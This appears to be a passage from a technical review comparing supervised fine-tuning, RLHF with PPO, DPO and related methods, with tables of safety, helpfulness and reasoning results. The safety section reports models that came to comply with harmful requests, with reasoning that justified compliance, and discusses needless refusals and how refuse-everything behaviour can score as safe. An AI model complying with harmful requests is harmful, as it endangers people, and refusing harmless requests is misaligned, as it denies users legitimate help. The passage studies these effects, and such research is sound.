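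Karouzos and colleagues' study of unfamiliar text does include RLHF. In a safety test, they trained models on preferences between answers about cybercrime, then tested them on requests about violence. SFT had included example answers on both subjects. An automatic filter judged 33% of the Llama base model's answers about violence to be safe, compared with 40% after SFT and 44% after RLHF with PPO. KTO, an offline method that learns from answers labelled good or bad one at a time, reached 64%, and 95.5% when a larger model supplied training answers about violence. As with news summaries, covering the new subject in the training data helped far more than RLHF did. The filter counts only unsafe answers, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

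Training models to reason can also weaken their safety. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long mathematical reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though the examples were unrelated to harm. The decline in safety was much smaller when the examples left out the reasoning. After training, the models' reasoning often included a justification for complying. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that SFT on safety data gives reasoning models uneven protection, depending on the dataset, and often makes them worse at reasoning. Reinforcement learning balanced safety and reasoning better.

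Better supervised data can also improve robustness. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trained models on varied examples of an assistant acting consistently on safe values, instead of mainly on refusals. Compared with standard SFT, this made them more resistant to unfamiliar kinds of hostile prompt and less likely to refuse harmless requests. This result compares two kinds of SFT, so it doesn't show how either performs against RLHF.

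A direct test would train the same base model with SFT and with RLHF on matched safety data, then count both harmful answers and needless refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) comes close. It trained three base models on the same 20,000 prompts using SFT, SFT with reasoning, and ORPO, an offline preference method. But it excluded RLHF and other methods that generate new answers during training, because the models would no longer be learning from the same data.

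We can't tell from released chat models whether RLHF makes models more robust to hostile inputs. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that one of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, while others behaved very differently. Their developers haven't disclosed enough about the training to explain the difference.

Even a direct test could give different results depending on how it measured harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter Llama model through five passes of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. As training went on, the model complied with more of the harmful requests, but its answers scored as less harmful on another automatic measure. The paper suggests that small models' answers are often too incoherent to judge reliably, and the two measures agreed better for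 larger models.

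## Do the gains come from reinforcement learning or from the preference data?

Most of the gain over SFT usually comes from the preference data. Training on the model's own fresh answers adds a smaller and less certain amount, and it doesn't require reinforcement learning, because a model can also learn from those answers with a supervised loss. The best evidence comes from experiments that use the same preferences for both methods to test whether a model finds better answers by exploring than by training on a fixed dataset.

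### A gap in DPO's loss

For a pair in which people preferred answer A to answer B, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B)))

where π₀ is the starting model and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose A and B both start with a probability of 10%, and β is 0.1. If training moves A to 20% and B to 5%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. It falls by the same amount if A drops to 5% and B to 1.25%, because A is again four times as likely as B. In the second case both answers have become rarer, and the freed probability has gone to answers that nobody compared.

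Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO can go wrong in ways that ideal RLHF can't, because any model that solves the RLHF objective also minimises DPO's loss, but the reverse isn't true. In their example, the starting model gives two answers 50% of the time each and never gives a third, and the only comparison favours the first answer over the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second answer has zero probability, even if the third then has 90%. RLHF rules this out because its KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the starting model never gives. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the penalty protects them less completely.

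The effect also occurs in practice. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with DPO on AlpacaFarm preferences, and both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely. When the model was larger and the paired answers differed more, the preferred answers became more likely, as intended.

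### PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, starting from Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model won 42% of comparisons, the DPO model won 30%, and the rest were ties. They also tried repeated DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model labels them and DPO trains on the new pairs. Against this version, PPO's lead shrank to 8 points (36% to 28%).

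A second experiment used preferences that put safety ahead of helpfulness. The dataset's own evaluation models scored the results.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both answers were unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
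| Four rounds of repeated DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on safe answers | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Some of DPO's weakness came from the data. Removing the pairs with two unsafe answers made the model safer and much more helpful. Training on freshly sampled answers raised safety to PPO's level, but the model remained unhelpful, so fresh sampling can't explain all of PPO's advantage here.

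Xu and colleagues also report large advantages for PPO in competitive programming, but these results are less relevant to RLHF because the reward came from test cases rather than human preferences. On one benchmark, PPO raised a 34-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 22.4%, while the DPO model produced meaningless fragments and scored zero. That zero looks more like the result of a failed run than a fair measure of DPO. A basic version of PPO also did badly on another programming benchmark, cutting the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other adjustments raised the share to 44.4%.

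Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader test. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a predecessor of Tülu 3, with both methods on five preference datasets. The table gives the average score across six areas, including factual knowledge and safety.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
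| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered far more, as the best and worst were over 6 points apart with either method. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, rates several qualities of each answer separately. Training on Chatbot Arena preferences made the model worse than it was after SFT, mainly because its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO.

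Results also varied by area, despite the small average difference. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness, largely because of one dataset, Nectar. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge, PPO's average lead was 3.4 points. Xu and colleagues also used a language model as judge, which may be why they found a clearer win for PPO on the Anthropic data than Ivison and colleagues did.

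### When fresh answers help

Tajwar and colleagues studied when on-policy sampling makes a difference. They varied how many answers the model generated before training on them, but always used 64 per update. Every update uses fresh answers if the model generates 64 at a time, but if it generates 256, the later updates use answers from an outdated version of the model.

The first experiments used rewards based on length, so that success could be measured exactly. In one task, shorter answers were always better, but the starting model rarely wrote very short ones, and PPO did better with fresher answers. In another, the ideal length was the average in the data, which the starting model already produced often, and freshness made little difference.

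Fresh sampling helps a model learn to produce rare answers because it can approach them in stages. Suppose its answers usually run to about 200 words, and it writes one of under 100 words only once in 1,000 attempts. Answers of 150 words may be common enough to earn rewards at the start. Once those become typical, answers of under 100 words appear often enough for training to reinforce them too.

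With AlpacaFarm's preferences, fresher answers also gave better results, as scored by a separate reward model. DPO benefited from fresh answers too. In the length tasks that required a large change, DPO trained on them beat both PPO and ordinary DPO.

### Supervised training on the model's own answers

"Supervised" describes a loss, while "fixed data" describes where the answers come from. A method can be supervised without using fixed answers, as Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, demonstrate. Their method repeats four steps:

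1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, for example 16.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The model trains on the highest-scoring answer with the usual SFT loss, plus a KL term that keeps it near the starting model.
4. The updated model writes the next set of answers.

SuperHF keeps RLHF's reward model and fresh sampling but replaces PPO. The remaining difference is that it never directly lowers the probability of a bad answer.

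| | Answers from a fixed dataset | Fresh answers from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Raises good answers only | SFT | SuperHF |
| Also lowers bad answers | DPO | PPO, DPO on fresh answers |

Starting from an instruction-tuned LLaMA 7B, SuperHF reached higher reward-model scores than PPO and did about equally well in GPT-4 evaluations. It was also much more stable. Across 100 training runs with varied settings, the reward rose in 85% of SuperHF runs but only 15% of PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs broke down. These results show that a supervised loss can capture much of the benefit of a learned reward, but not that SuperHF beats well-tuned RLHF, because a PPO setup that fails this often is a weak baseline. SuperHF's main drawback is longer training.

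Lowering the probability of bad answers also appears to help. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments on fixed data, DPO improved reward scores much more than SFT on the preferred answers alone. The earlier AlpacaFarm study also found no gain from further SFT on preferred answers.

### Why a detour through a reward model can help

The fresh answers a model generates during RLHF add no new human judgements. The reward model that scores them is trained on people's preferences only through the original comparisons, and may have lost some of that information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO produce the same model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

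The proof rests on the solution to the RLHF objective, which gives each language model a matching reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives DPO's loss, so fitting a reward model and fitting a language model are mathematically the same problem.

Yet in practice the methods gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO's loss for both the offline and online versions, so the optimiser couldn't explain any difference. They trained the offline version directly on human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, generated 25 summaries of each post with the language model, and applied DPO to the summaries with the highest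 and lowest reward. The online version had a higher win rate with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data.

They then tested several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training takes more steps | Gave both methods the same number | Online training stayed ahead |
| Online training stays closer to the starting model | Used the same penalty for both | Online training stayed ahead |
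| Extra samples make the optimum easier to find | Nearly tripled the number of prompts | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Took all the compared answers from one SFT model | A round of online training still improved the DPO model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Also tested them on familiar answers | They were already more accurate there |

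Swamy and colleagues propose instead that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. Checking a route through a maze, for example, only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. If neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a good reward model but not a good language model. Online training then searches only among language models that score well under a simple reward model, while DPO searches among all of them.

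If this account is right, the online advantage should disappear when checking an output is as hard as producing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first asked for summaries of only two words, which leaves little to plan, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. They then used ROUGE-L to decide which summary was better. Judging by that standard requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. In that test, online training gave no improvement.

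The tests fit the theory well but don't settle it, because two-word summaries would leave less room for one model to be better than another even if the theory were wrong. Swamy and colleagues report that a reward model much smaller than the language model chose summaries almost as well as one of equal size, which they take as evidence that judging summaries is simple. Ivison and colleagues found that the reward model's size did matter on a wider range of tasks. In best-of-16 sampling, a reward model with 70 billion parameters raised the average score by 10.3 points, against 5.8 for one with 13 billion.

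### Does reinforcement learning find new answers?

Fresh sampling could help a model by making its occasional good answers more common or by leading it to answers it could not produce before. The clearest evidence on this comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can count the correct answers. That evidence applies to RLHF only by analogy.

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 63% on average and the base model 10%. With 50 attempts, the base model solves 99.5% on average (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), while the trained model can't exceed 70%.

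To reduce the effect of luck, researchers generate more than k attempts and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of attempts, c is the number that are correct, and C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to models trained for mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher with few attempts, but the base models generally overtook them with tens or hundreds. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B during training on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The other test, MATH500, uses problems from a different source.

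| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

With training, the model became much more reliable but eventually solved fewer problems within 256 attempts. On a 30-problem competition from 2024, a trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 its base model had solved. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success, since researchers who read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

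The decline was modest and did not appear in every comparison. After 150 training steps, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms on Omni-MATH, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1%. In Khan and colleagues' experiment with a smaller Qwen model, reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of problems solved within 100 attempts.

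SFT on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. A fixed dataset can therefore help a model solve more problems than its own exploration did, provided another model has already found the solutions.

Later work has focused on longer or better-organised training. *ProRL* (Liu et al., May 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), which cites *ProRL*, argues instead that reinforcement learning constrains models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can surpass its base if it trains on problems in a planned order (a curriculum).

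*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds some evidence that reinforcement learning both makes a model's existing solutions more likely and improves its reasoning. It examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model could already solve 23.5% of them on average in a single attempt, and all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training also improved reasoning modestly, though learning to format answers correctly produced a much larger gain.

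The line between a new answer and a rare one depends partly on how many attempts researchers allow. Yue and colleagues note that even random text would contain a correct solution after enough tries. For someone who asks a question once, turning a correct one-in-a-thousand answer into the usual one is a real improvement. Their experiments also used models of at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, and they leave open whether more training would let models go beyond what their base models can do.

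### How much of the gain needs reinforcement learning?

In Ivison and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback, DPO on the fixed comparisons raised the average score by 4.2 points over SFT. Switching to PPO added 1.2 points, and using the 70-billion-parameter reward model added another 0.6. So roughly 70% of the total gain needed only the fixed comparisons. The share will differ elsewhere, since fresh sampling made a larger difference to Swamy and colleagues' summaries and almost none when good answers were already common.

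A reward model is also useful because it can score answers to prompts for which nobody has collected preferences. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on grade-school mathematics prompts with the larger reward model, accuracy on new problems of that kind rose from 46% to 62%. It had reached 58% with prompts from UltraFeedback. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mixture didn't raise the overall average, and weaker reward models performed poorly on unfamiliar prompts.

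SuperHF and DPO on fresh answers share these advantages with PPO, because they also use a reward model and can train on new prompts. The strongest evidence for PPO itself is Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, in which PPO kept answers helpful and repeated DPO did not. For most uses, the evidence favours improving the preference comparisons first, then adding fresh answers if the model rarely produces good ones, and then choosing between PPO and simpler ways of training on them.
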